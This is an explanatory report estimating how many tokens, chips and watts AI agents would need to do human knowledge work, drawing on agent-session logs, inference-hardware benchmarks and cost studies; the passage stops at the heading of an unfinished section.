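# How much computing power and electricity AI agents would need to do knowledge work

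## What the estimate measures and the terms it uses

Knowledge work is work whose main product is information or decisions, such as software, accounts, contracts, designs, research, and management. Roughly a billion people do it worldwide. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses an estimate of about 100 million for the United States. AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with little human direction, calling tools such as a file editor or a web search and reading the results. Each running agent uses part of a chip in a data center and the electricity that part draws. Estimates of agents' needs measure how much chip capacity and electricity they would use to do a given share of the world's knowledge work.

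For a billion workers, each watt per worker adds up to a gigawatt (a billion watts), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts under full load. It puts the total capacity of AI data centers in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State. One chip per worker would therefore take a thousand gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is dozens of times the industry's capacity, while a hundredth of a chip per worker would take ten gigawatts, which the industry already had. The power needed therefore depends almost entirely on what fraction of a chip one agent needs and how many agents it takes to match one person.

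Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The computing power used for training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but every task requires more inference, so the computing power agents need grows with the amount of work they do. Training and inference compete for the same chips. When Li and Bye converted a count of future chips into possible revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the computing power would go to inference that customers pay for, which they call conservative.

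### One step of an agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its context is the text it can read at a given step, including instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier output. The model carries nothing else over from one step to the next, so any earlier information it needs has to be in the context.

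In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. They define a session as the whole conversation, a request as one task the user sets within it, and a step as one model call plus any tool calls it triggers. The agents averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls per request.

At each step the model first reads its context, a phase engineers call prefill. It then writes its output one token at a time, which they call decode. The output usually ends in a tool call, say a command that runs a set of software tests. A computer runs the command, the result goes onto the end of the context, and the next step begins with a longer context than the last. The loop stops when the model gives an answer without calling a tool. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write the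 loop as a recurrence, which in simplified notation reads:

H(i+1) = H(i) + z(i) + o(i)

Here H(i) is the context before step i, z(i) is everything the model writes at that step (its reasoning, messages and tool calls), and o(i) is what the tools return. The plus signs mean joining text end to end.

Agents therefore read far more than they write. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model's input was about 119,000 tokens of old context and 875 new tokens, and its output was 214 tokens. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a similar imbalance in another set of Claude Code sessions, where the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Both samples come from programming, so their contexts are probably longer than those in other knowledge work. When Yuan and colleagues ran a Qwen model on general-assistant tasks,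 the context averaged a little over 50,000 tokens, compared with roughly 70,000 to 80,000 for software engineering.

### Stored context

During prefill, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to draw information from them. If the server keeps these numbers after a step, in what engineers call the KV cache, it has to process only the new tokens at the next step. Otherwise it must compute the keys and values for all the earlier tokens again.

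Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of context and grows by 1,750 tokens a step, close to the average growth that Zhu and colleagues measured. After 100 steps the context holds 195,000 tokens, but the model has read its context 100 times, for a total of about 10.7 million tokens. Without a cache, the chips would process all of those tokens from scratch, more than fifty times the length of the final context. This repeated processing grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *CacheWise* (2026), another study of Claude Code sessions, found that without cache reuse, coding agents have about 21 times as much prefill per token of output as chatbots do.

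Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for these tokens. Even so, the chips reprocessed 3.8 times as many tokens after cache misses as they processed for new text. Most misses happen when a person stops to read or think for so long that the server clears the idle session. An agent that works unattended would wait for people less often, though a long tool call can have the same effect.

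The cache also takes up memory, even while the agent waits for a tool. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, for which 8,000 tokens of context fill 280 megabytes. At that rate, the median context in the *TraceLab* sample fills about 4.2 gigabytes for one agent. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports that coding sessions overflow it by the time 40 run at once. Newer chips have more. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) loaded a server of Nvidia B300 chips with 384 agent sessions and found 91% of the input already in fast memory. On a server of B200 chips, which have a third less memory, the figure was only 73% with 196 sessions, and nearly 20% of the input had to be fetched from slower memory.

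### Why memory speed limits output

An AI chip's speed is limited either by how fast it does arithmetic or by how fast it moves data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In prefill, the chip loads the weights once and applies them to thousands of input tokens in parallel, so arithmetic is the limit. In decode, moving data is the limit, because each output token depends on the one before it, and the chip must read the weights and the agent's KV cache again for every token while doing relatively little arithmetic on them.

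In Epoch AI's example, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so one pass over the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Serving one agent at a time would be very wasteful, so servers decode for many agents in a batch, and each pass over the weights yields a token for every agent in it. Agents cannot share caches, because each has its own history. With 4.2 gigabytes of cache per agent, the rack spends as much time reading caches as weights once the batch reaches about 120 agents, and adding more agents beyond that helps less and less.

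Context length greatly affects how many tokens chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they ran only Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output, the figure is 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, it is 500 million, so making the input 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40. The calculation assumes that each request processes its whole input from scratch (a full prefill), so agents that reuse cached input should produce more than the second figure suggests.

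How much better depends on whether prefill or decode dominates once the cache works. Yuan and colleagues found that decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the time their models spent on requests, but a request's time is different from its share of the chip. Servers usually decode many requests together but run each prefill alone, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), so a second of prefill uses more of the chip than a second of one agent's decode. Yuan and colleagues also tested two fairly small models on two chips, and they warn that many long sessions at once can push caches out of memory and make the server repeat the prefill work.

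### Units of computing and power

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's rated speed is its FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides a chip's peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

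The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, so it is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Converting H100-equivalents into agents at a fixed rate will therefore underestimate how many agents newer chips can serve.

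A watt is a rate of energy use and a watt-hour is an amount of energy, so a 1,000-watt chip that runs for a day uses 24 kilowatt-hours, and one gigawatt sustained for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours. Power plants and grid connections have to be large enough for the highest rate of use, while fuel and electricity bills depend on the total energy used.

Power estimates also depend on which equipment they count. Chip power covers the AI chips alone. Server power adds the ordinary processors, networking and fans around them, and facility power adds cooling and the losses in the building's electrical system. It is not always clear which of these a published figure covers. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that this was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 1,100 watts each. The Decoder's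 *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million, or at least about 670 watts each. Different chips may explain part of the gap, but its size is also consistent with the first figure covering whole facilities and the second only the hardware.

Analysts use "utilization" for both the share of time a chip is busy and the share of its rated speed it reaches while busy. Both are well below 100%. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and estimated that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, though the 30% also includes the effect of delays in moving data between chips. These corrections lowered the predicted output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

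### The two formulas

The running-agent route starts from the number of agents at work at the same moment:

power = worker-equivalents × agents running per worker × chip watts per agent × overhead factor

A worker-equivalent is the output of one full-time human knowledge worker. The number of agents running per worker depends on the agents' speed, quality of work and hours. An agent that matched a person hour for hour but ran nonstop would work 168 hours a week, compared with the person's 40, so it would take about 0.24 agents on average to match one worker. Li and Bye make this conversion when they equate 1.9 billion agents running nonstop with the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. They count only hours, and they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. If companies mostly want their agents during office hours, the number at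 the peak is closer to one per worker, and the power supply has to meet that peak.

Chip watts per agent is the power of a chip divided by the number of agents it serves at once. This figure and the number of agents per worker have to use the same definition of an agent. SemiAnalysis counts a main agent and the helper agents it launches as one, even when several of them call the model at the same time. Counting each helper separately gives fewer watts per agent and more agents per worker. The overhead factor is facility power divided by chip power. If the rest of the server adds 50% to the chips' power draw and the building adds 20% to that total, the factor is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8.

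The token route starts from the amount of text instead:

energy per year = worker-equivalents × workdays × tokens per workday × energy per token × overhead factor

The estimate's inputs are the number of workdays in a year (about 250), the tokens an agent uses to produce what a person does in eight hours, and the energy the chips use per token. The last is the easiest to get wrong, because different kinds of tokens take different amounts of energy. In the *TraceLab* sample, cached input made up about 95% of all tokens and output only 0.3%, but at list prices cached input accounted for 59.5% of the cost, fresh input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. Prices are only a rough proxy for energy, but energy per token also depends on the mix of tokens, so a figure for one mix may not hold for another. Multiplying the energy of an output token by a total that is nearly all cached input would greatly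 overestimate the energy used. It is safer to calculate the energy for cached input, fresh input and output separately and add them up.

Dividing energy per year by 8,760 hours gives average power. The two routes should then agree, because an agent's chip watts equal its tokens per second times the joules (watt-seconds) per token. For example, using numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, 100 million worker-equivalents, a quarter of an agent running per worker, 400 chip watts per agent and an overhead factor of 1.8 give 18 gigawatts by the running-agent route. If each workday takes 20 million tokens, the token route gives the same result when the average token uses about 0.63 joules. If the measured energy per token were far from that, either one of the other inputs would be wrong or the measurements would describe different models or different mixes of tokens.

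## How many tokens a day of knowledge work takes

Tokens per workday is the least certain input to the token route. Published estimates range from 240,000 to about 240 million, a factor of 1,000. Agents differ a lot in how much text they process for the same result, but a good part of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Some count only new text, while others count old text again each time a model re-reads it. The "day" can also mean a day of human labor that an agent replaces, a day of one agent's running time, or the working day of an employee who uses agents.

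### Estimates from human thought and from benchmarks

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. To convert a person's day of reading, thinking and writing into tokens, Epoch used a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, because counting only spoken or written words would miss most of the thinking. Eight hours at that speed is 380 × 60 × 8 = 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens.

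Epoch AI's first estimate treats a token of model text as equal to a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubted. GPT-5, for example, can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it. The second estimate therefore drew on the software tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, records how long they take, and runs agents on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

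Multiplying by eight assumes that a workday is eight separate one-hour tasks, but METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

An older benchmark, RE-Bench (2024), had agents work on machine-learning research problems in eight-hour runs. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes the RE-Bench paper's averages of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per run. Each run cost about $123, or roughly $4.20 per million tokens, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert. The RE-Bench paper notes that proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper. However, the agents did not produce eight hours' worth of expert work in a run. A METR (2026) note on comparing the costs of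 agents and people cites RE-Bench as a case where agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Those agents would have needed more than 29 million tokens to match a full expert day, if they could have matched it at all.

A newer benchmark of research tasks gives a lower number. *EpiBench* (2026) reports 39 hours of work for human experts and 37.7 million tokens for Kimi-K2.5, an openly available model. That is about 7.7 million tokens per eight expert hours. However, agents succeeded far less often than the experts, so this figure counts the tokens used to attempt the work, not necessarily to complete it.

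### Estimates from agents at work

In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) compared token spending with labor cost for jobs at their own firm, SemiAnalysis, such as turning Excel models into dashboards, building financial models and analyzing company earnings. One outside reading of their table puts eight hours of such work at roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. Turning that into a token count takes the blended price. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, had list prices per million tokens of $5 for fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The firm's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, with over 90% of the input coming from the cache. Assuming 91%, every 301 tokens consist of 273 cached, 27 fresh and 1 output, and the average price per million is

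(273 × $0.50 + 27 × $5 + 1 × $25) / 301 ≈ $0.99

which is also the firm's own estimate. At that price $7 to $30 buys 7 to 30 million tokens. These are examples the firm picked to show how well agents pay off, so tasks on which agents did badly are probably missing.

SemiAnalysis as a whole uses far more than this, just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month according to Nishball and colleagues, or about 240 million per working day. Some employees use over 100 billion a month. If a person's day of work took 7 to 30 million tokens, the average employee's agents would be doing the work of 8 to 34 more people. Some of that may be real, since the firm reports that agents do analysis it could not have done before. Many of the other tokens probably went to work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or produced nothing useful. Other companies limit spending per employee, and SemiAnalysis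 found that the higher budgets, at firms such as Workday and Stripe, are about $2,000 a month. At $0.99 per million tokens, that would buy about 96 million tokens per working day.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a more ordinary case, ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The engineer's 752 task requests used 992.5 million tokens, or nearly 20 million per weekday and 1.3 million per request. This total excludes tokens used by the helper agents that the main agent launched, which made another 1,438 model calls. Claude Code's main logs record only each helper's last call, so counts based on them understate the tokens used by helpers about tenfold. The logs also don't record how much of the engineer's own work the agent replaced.

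A much larger example comes from Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer and the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that he ran about 100 coding agents at once and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws, wrote fixes and watched performance. That averages about 201 million tokens per agent per day, in about 2,500 model calls, or one every 34 seconds. The bill was $1.3 million, but would have been about $300,000 if the agents had not run in a faster, more expensive mode. OpenAI paid, so Steinberger had little reason to economize.

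The Next Web compares these agents' work with that of a mid-sized engineering team. At 30 million tokens per workday-equivalent, 603 billion tokens would amount to about 20,000 workdays, or a month's work for more than 900 engineers. If the agents instead did a month's work for a team of 50 engineers, they used nearly 600 million tokens per workday-equivalent.

The table puts these figures on an eight-hour or one-workday basis.

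| Estimate | Millions of tokens | What the day measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 0.24 | A person's thinking, with no re-reading |
| Epoch AI, METR's tasks | 0.8–8 | Eight one-hour human tasks |
| *EpiBench* | 7.7 | Expert hours of work attempted, with many failures |
| Nishball and colleagues, analyst tasks | 7–30 | Hours of analyst labor replaced |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 20 | An engineer's weekday with one main agent |
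| RE-Bench, from Milkweed | 29.5 | Eight hours of an agent's running time |
| The Next Web | 67 | Eight hours of an agent's running time |
| Nishball and colleagues, whole firm | 240 | An employee's working day with any number of agents |

### Why the figures are so far apart

Most of the gap between Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens and the tens of millions in the logs comes from re-reading. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the model read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, new input made up only about 0.9% of all tokens and output about 0.3%. A 20-million-token workday with the same mix would contain roughly 180,000 tokens of new input and 70,000 of output, a total close to Epoch AI's figure for human thought. The match is partly luck, but 240,000 and 20 million can describe the same day's work. The proportions vary with the setup. In the experiments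 of *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), each run processed about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new.

Re-reading also makes token use grow faster than the length of a task. Take the earlier example of a context that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,750 a step, and suppose that an hour of human work takes an agent 25 steps. A one-hour task then takes about 1 million tokens, and eight of them in separate sessions take 8.2 million. A single eight-hour task of 200 steps in one session takes 38.8 million, nearly five times as much. An agent near its context limit replaces the history with a summary and starts accumulating again, so from then on tokens rise roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues found such summaries in 9.7% of sessions.

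Some of the re-reading is avoidable. In the logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the cached text read per model call grew 5.3-fold over a session, from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Most of what the agent kept re-reading was left over from earlier tasks. They calculate that starting every task with a fresh context would have cut the energy by about 60%. But removing context can also raise the bill. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, cite an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results, after which the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to recover the lost information.

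How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems for which professionals had estimated how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between those estimates and the tokens the agents used was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems that experts estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Differences like these average out over millions of tasks. The larger gap in this evidence is long tasks, since the experts estimated that only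 three of the 500 problems would take more than four hours. For longer computer-use tasks, *RecreationWorld* (2026) reports averages of 23 to 259 million input tokens per attempt, depending on the model and operating system, but gives no human times for comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether an hour's worth of work gets more expensive as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task an agent can manage against spending per task to estimate that GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The higher figure is about what a software engineer costs. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the price of an older one, and Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower. Correcting the price would lower both figures by the same proportion,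 so the ninefold rise would remain. A bigger weakness of his method is that the chart shows a spending limit, which has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model sometimes completes. Dividing that limit by the length of task the model completes half the time overstates the cost of a typical task.

The same caution applies to a similar chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated could complete half of tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes. It appears to have needed a budget of tens of millions of tokens to reach that length. If the model had used the full budget on every task, a workday's worth of tasks would have taken around 100 million tokens.

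Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues instead that an agent's cost grows in proportion to the size of the task, as a person's does, until the task nears the limit of what the model can do, and that each further gain then takes much more computing. Better models raise that limit, so they can do longer tasks for the same fraction of the human cost. The post illustrates this with invented data, but it agrees with *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) by Cunningham, an economist at METR, which concludes that for most tasks, agents either cost less than people or can't do the work at all. If that is right, tokens per hour of human work should stay fairly steady for the tasks that companies would hand over, apart from the extra re-reading in long sessions.

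Agents' speed explains much of the remaining difference between estimates. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The average request that Zhu and colleagues recorded took 4.3 minutes and about 1.4 million tokens. At that rate, an agent would process about 150 million tokens in eight hours. If it worked five times as fast as a person, it would do five days' work in that time, using about 30 million tokens for each. The very large figures for a day of running time are therefore consistent with 7 to 30 million tokens for the equivalent of one human workday, if the agent's extra speed produces extra useful work.

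Multiplying that pace by 24 hours gives about 450 million tokens a day, which overestimates what most agents use because few keep it up around the clock. Steinberger's agents used 201 million, less than half as many. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined one day of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working.

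The choice of model and software can matter as much as any of this. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares two periods of coding work, one with Claude Opus and one with GLM, a Chinese model run on local hardware. Both periods produced similar amounts of code, but Opus processed 15.31 billion input tokens and GLM 900 million, a 17-fold difference. The difference in computing was much smaller, because 99.3% of the Opus input came from the cache. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and that a gap remained on problems that every model solved. SemiAnalysis argues that Claude Mythos, which costs five times as much per token as Opus, offsets much of the higher price by solving the same problem with fewer tokens.

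### Failed attempts

Most of these figures are tokens per attempt. An employer cares about tokens per accepted result, which include the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the agent tries again until it succeeds, it will fail (1 − p)/p times on average before the first success and make 1/p attempts in all. So

tokens per accepted result = S + F × (1 − p)/p + V/p

where S is the tokens in a successful attempt, F the tokens in a failed one and V the tokens spent checking each attempt. Take, purely for illustration, 10 million tokens for a success, 15 million for a failure and 1 million for a check. With a 50% success rate an accepted result takes 27 million tokens, and with 25% it takes 59 million.

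Failed attempts probably do use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. Runs that used many tokens often involved viewing and editing the same files repeatedly. The researchers suggest that models have no reliable way to detect when a problem is too hard for them and stop.

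Retrying doesn't always help, either. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks it always fails, the formula has no finite answer, because the tokens are wasted and a person has to do the work. Automatic tests also pass some work that a careful reviewer would reject, and METR reports that agents score substantially lower when reviewers judge the work as a whole. In its experiments on speeding up a small language model's training, METR thought the project's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best agents' contributions.

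The link between tokens and accepted work is weakest in everyday use. Agarwal and colleagues compared five weeks of token records for 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, with the code changes (commits) each engineer made. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). Commits leave out a lot of work, and in nearly nine out of ten evaluations of agents, technical staff reported also using them for tasks other than coding, such as research and planning. Engineers also choose how much to use agents, so the 10% isn't a clean measure of the effect of using more tokens. But it fits another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, in which a company roughly doubled its rate of merged code while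 its token spending rose at least 20-fold. If extra tokens add this little output, dividing a company's usage by its headcount gives a poor estimate of how many tokens it would take to replace one worker.

### The human workday as a unit

All of these conversions assume that some number of tokens is worth one human workday. METR's description of its tasks gives reasons to doubt that. The people who set its time estimates come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work. Someone who knows the project would often finish sooner. If an insider needs only half the time, a workday of insider labor takes twice as many tokens as the METR-based estimate implies. Most of the tasks are also in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects the length of task that agents can handle to differ by several orders of magnitude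 across the economy. We can't infer from a count of tokens per workday in software how many tokens a day of management would take, or whether an agent could do that work at all.

The number of tokens that matches a day of human work can also change within a single project. In its note on comparing costs, METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,400, to make training 1% faster. It then spent more than $10,000 on six long agent runs. Up to a certain budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, money spent on an agent bought more progress than the same money spent on people. Beyond it, people did better. The horizon was between $0 and $3,000 depending on the model. No fixed number of tokens per workday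 can describe both stages. In most of the runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was for experiments the agents ran on AI chips, which a token count leaves out.

Some agent work uses tokens, and therefore chips and power, without replacing any human work. An example is an analysis that SemiAnalysis would never have assigned to a person.

Defenders of human-based units accept much of this. METR (2026) argues in a note on measures of model ability that such units are easy to interpret and carry over to new tasks. If the length of human task an agent can handle were stable, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. Redwood Research concedes that the cost of human labor is not a fundamental measure of a task's size, but says it corresponds to economic usefulness and presumably tracks any natural measure of size in most fields. Human-based units are also practical for power estimates,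 because the share of the workforce that agents might replace is counted in people, and the calculation has to convert people into tokens at some point.

METR considers money a more natural unit than time because it can combine tokens, labor and experiments. SemiAnalysis prefers cost per task to cost per token. But money is awkward for estimating power use because token prices include the provider's profit. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within a few months in 2026, so a dollar spent on tokens at the end of that period covered about half as much computing cost as at the start.

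For the software and analyst work that agents already do, the best-supported estimate is 10 to 30 million tokens per workday-equivalent, at least nine-tenths of them cached input. The analyst tasks, the single engineer's logs and the pace of the agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded all support that range, though none of them measures accepted output directly. The total could fall to a few million for short tasks with fresh contexts and an efficient model, or exceed 100 million with harder work, frequent failures or careless use. The range may also shift as models improve, because a better model may need fewer tokens for a given task but companies may give it longer tasks.

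## How many chips and watts a running agent takes

The power needed for 10 to 30 million tokens of daily work depends mainly on how many agents share a chip. Measurements from 2026 range from about 16 watts of chip power per agent, on a rack serving thousands of agents at once, to nearly 800 watts for an agent with a small server to itself.

### How agents share a server

Each agent added to a batch spreads the cost of reading the weights further, but its KV cache makes every decoding step a little longer. If memory speed is the only limit, then

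tokens per second per agent = B / (W + N × K)

where B is the rate at which the system reads memory, W the size of the weights, N the number of agents and K the size of one agent's cache.

In Epoch AI's figures for a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, the rack reads about 173 terabytes a second at 30% of its rated memory speed, and the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Suppose each agent has a context of 27,000 tokens, which fills about 0.95 gigabytes, and each chip draws 1,000 watts.

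| Agents at once | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second in total | Chip watts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 29,000 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 120,000 | 72 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 160,000 | 18 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 cuts the power per agent to a tenth and slows each agent by a factor of only 2.4. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 cuts the power per agent to a quarter but slows each agent to a third of its speed, so the energy per token falls by only about a quarter. The calculation excludes prefill and the time agents spend waiting for tools.

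Watts per agent are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the agent's speed. An agent that writes 40 tokens a second draws a quarter of the power of one that writes 120, but it takes three times as long to write the same text, so an employer may need more agents for a day's work. Providers choose a speed according to who is waiting for the output. Quilici and colleagues consider a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds for the first token too long for most interactive services. They see a use for slower, more efficient settings in very long agent runs, where delay matters less.

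### The AA-AgentPerf benchmark

The most direct measurement of how many agents real hardware can serve comes from *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware. The firm recorded coding agents fixing issues in public code repositories, then replayed the sessions on each hardware system. Sessions run for up to 200 turns, and requests have 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. The first model tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model that uses about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

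The test doubles the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the largest number that still passes. To pass at a given target speed, a system must deliver at least three quarters of its responses at that speed or faster. It must also start 95% of its responses within a time limit, which is ten seconds for the slowest target speed. Artificial Analysis allows techniques that providers use in practice, such as reusing caches, running prefill and decode on separate chips, and speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

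NVIDIA, which makes the chips, published results for two of its systems at 30 tokens a second per agent. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips. The H200 is a chip from the previous generation, Hopper, and usually comes in servers of eight. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first two by division.

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt of chip power | 61,400 | 2,600 |
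| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Chip watts per agent | 16 | 385 |
| Chips per agent | 0.017 | 0.7 |
| Power draw per chip, in watts | 940 | 540 |

The H200 is limited mainly by memory. The two chips differ far less than this in arithmetic speed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights would fill 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and a server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves little for caches. At 1.4 agents per chip, the server handles about 11 agents. A GB300 rack has about 20,000 gigabytes, of which the weights need only a few percent, and it handles about 4,100 agents.

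The gap between the chips themselves is probably smaller than 24 to 1, because the software may account for part of it. NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and expects that it has more room to improve. On SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with the same model.

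Published accounts of the AgentPerf results give different target speeds. Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. NVIDIA's technical post, which gives the 61,400 figure, lists 30, 100 and 300, while a second NVIDIA post on the same results mentions 20 and 60. Both posts describe the GB300's advantage as "up to 20x", although the figures in the table work out to 24x. If the 61,400 agents ran at 20 tokens a second, the formula above suggests that at 30 the rack would serve about a third fewer, and each would take about 25 watts.

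No newer figure settles this, because Artificial Analysis has since changed what it reports. In September 2026 the main chart on its *AA-AgentPerf* page still showed concurrent agents per megawatt. By November Artificial Analysis had replaced that measure with total tokens per second per megawatt, for a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The total counts both input and output, and *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* specifies that input includes tokens read from the cache. Most of the total is therefore text the model had already processed, and converting the total back into a number of agents would require knowing how many tokens each agent processes per second.

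### How benchmark agents differ from deployed ones

The contexts in AgentPerf are short compared with the median of about 119,000 tokens in the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded. Contexts of that length need 4.2-gigabyte caches, and with caches that large the formula gives about 1,250 agents per rack at 30 tokens a second instead of about 5,600. Power per agent would rise from 16 to about 70 watts.

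Deployed agents also pause for longer than those in AgentPerf, which wait a median of about one second after each tool call, and never more than five, and so call the model almost continuously. A real agent may wait minutes for a set of tests or for a person, and the chips can serve other agents meanwhile. In the B300 test by Quilici and colleagues, the contexts averaged about 110,000 tokens, yet each of the server's eight chips handled 48 sessions. At 1,000 watts per chip, that is about 21 watts per session. The test replayed sessions with their original pauses and set no minimum speed, so its agents may have done less work per hour than those in AgentPerf.

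The benchmark also gives a rough energy per token, which is needed for the token route. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds per step, enough for a few hundred tokens of output, the wait for the first token and a short tool call. In eight hours it takes 1,440 steps and processes 39 million tokens, nearly all of them cached. Its share of the chips draws 16 watts and so uses 470 kilojoules in that time, or about 0.012 joules per token. On H200s the same calculation gives 0.28 joules per token. These values apply only to agents' usual mix of tokens.

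### One agent on its own server

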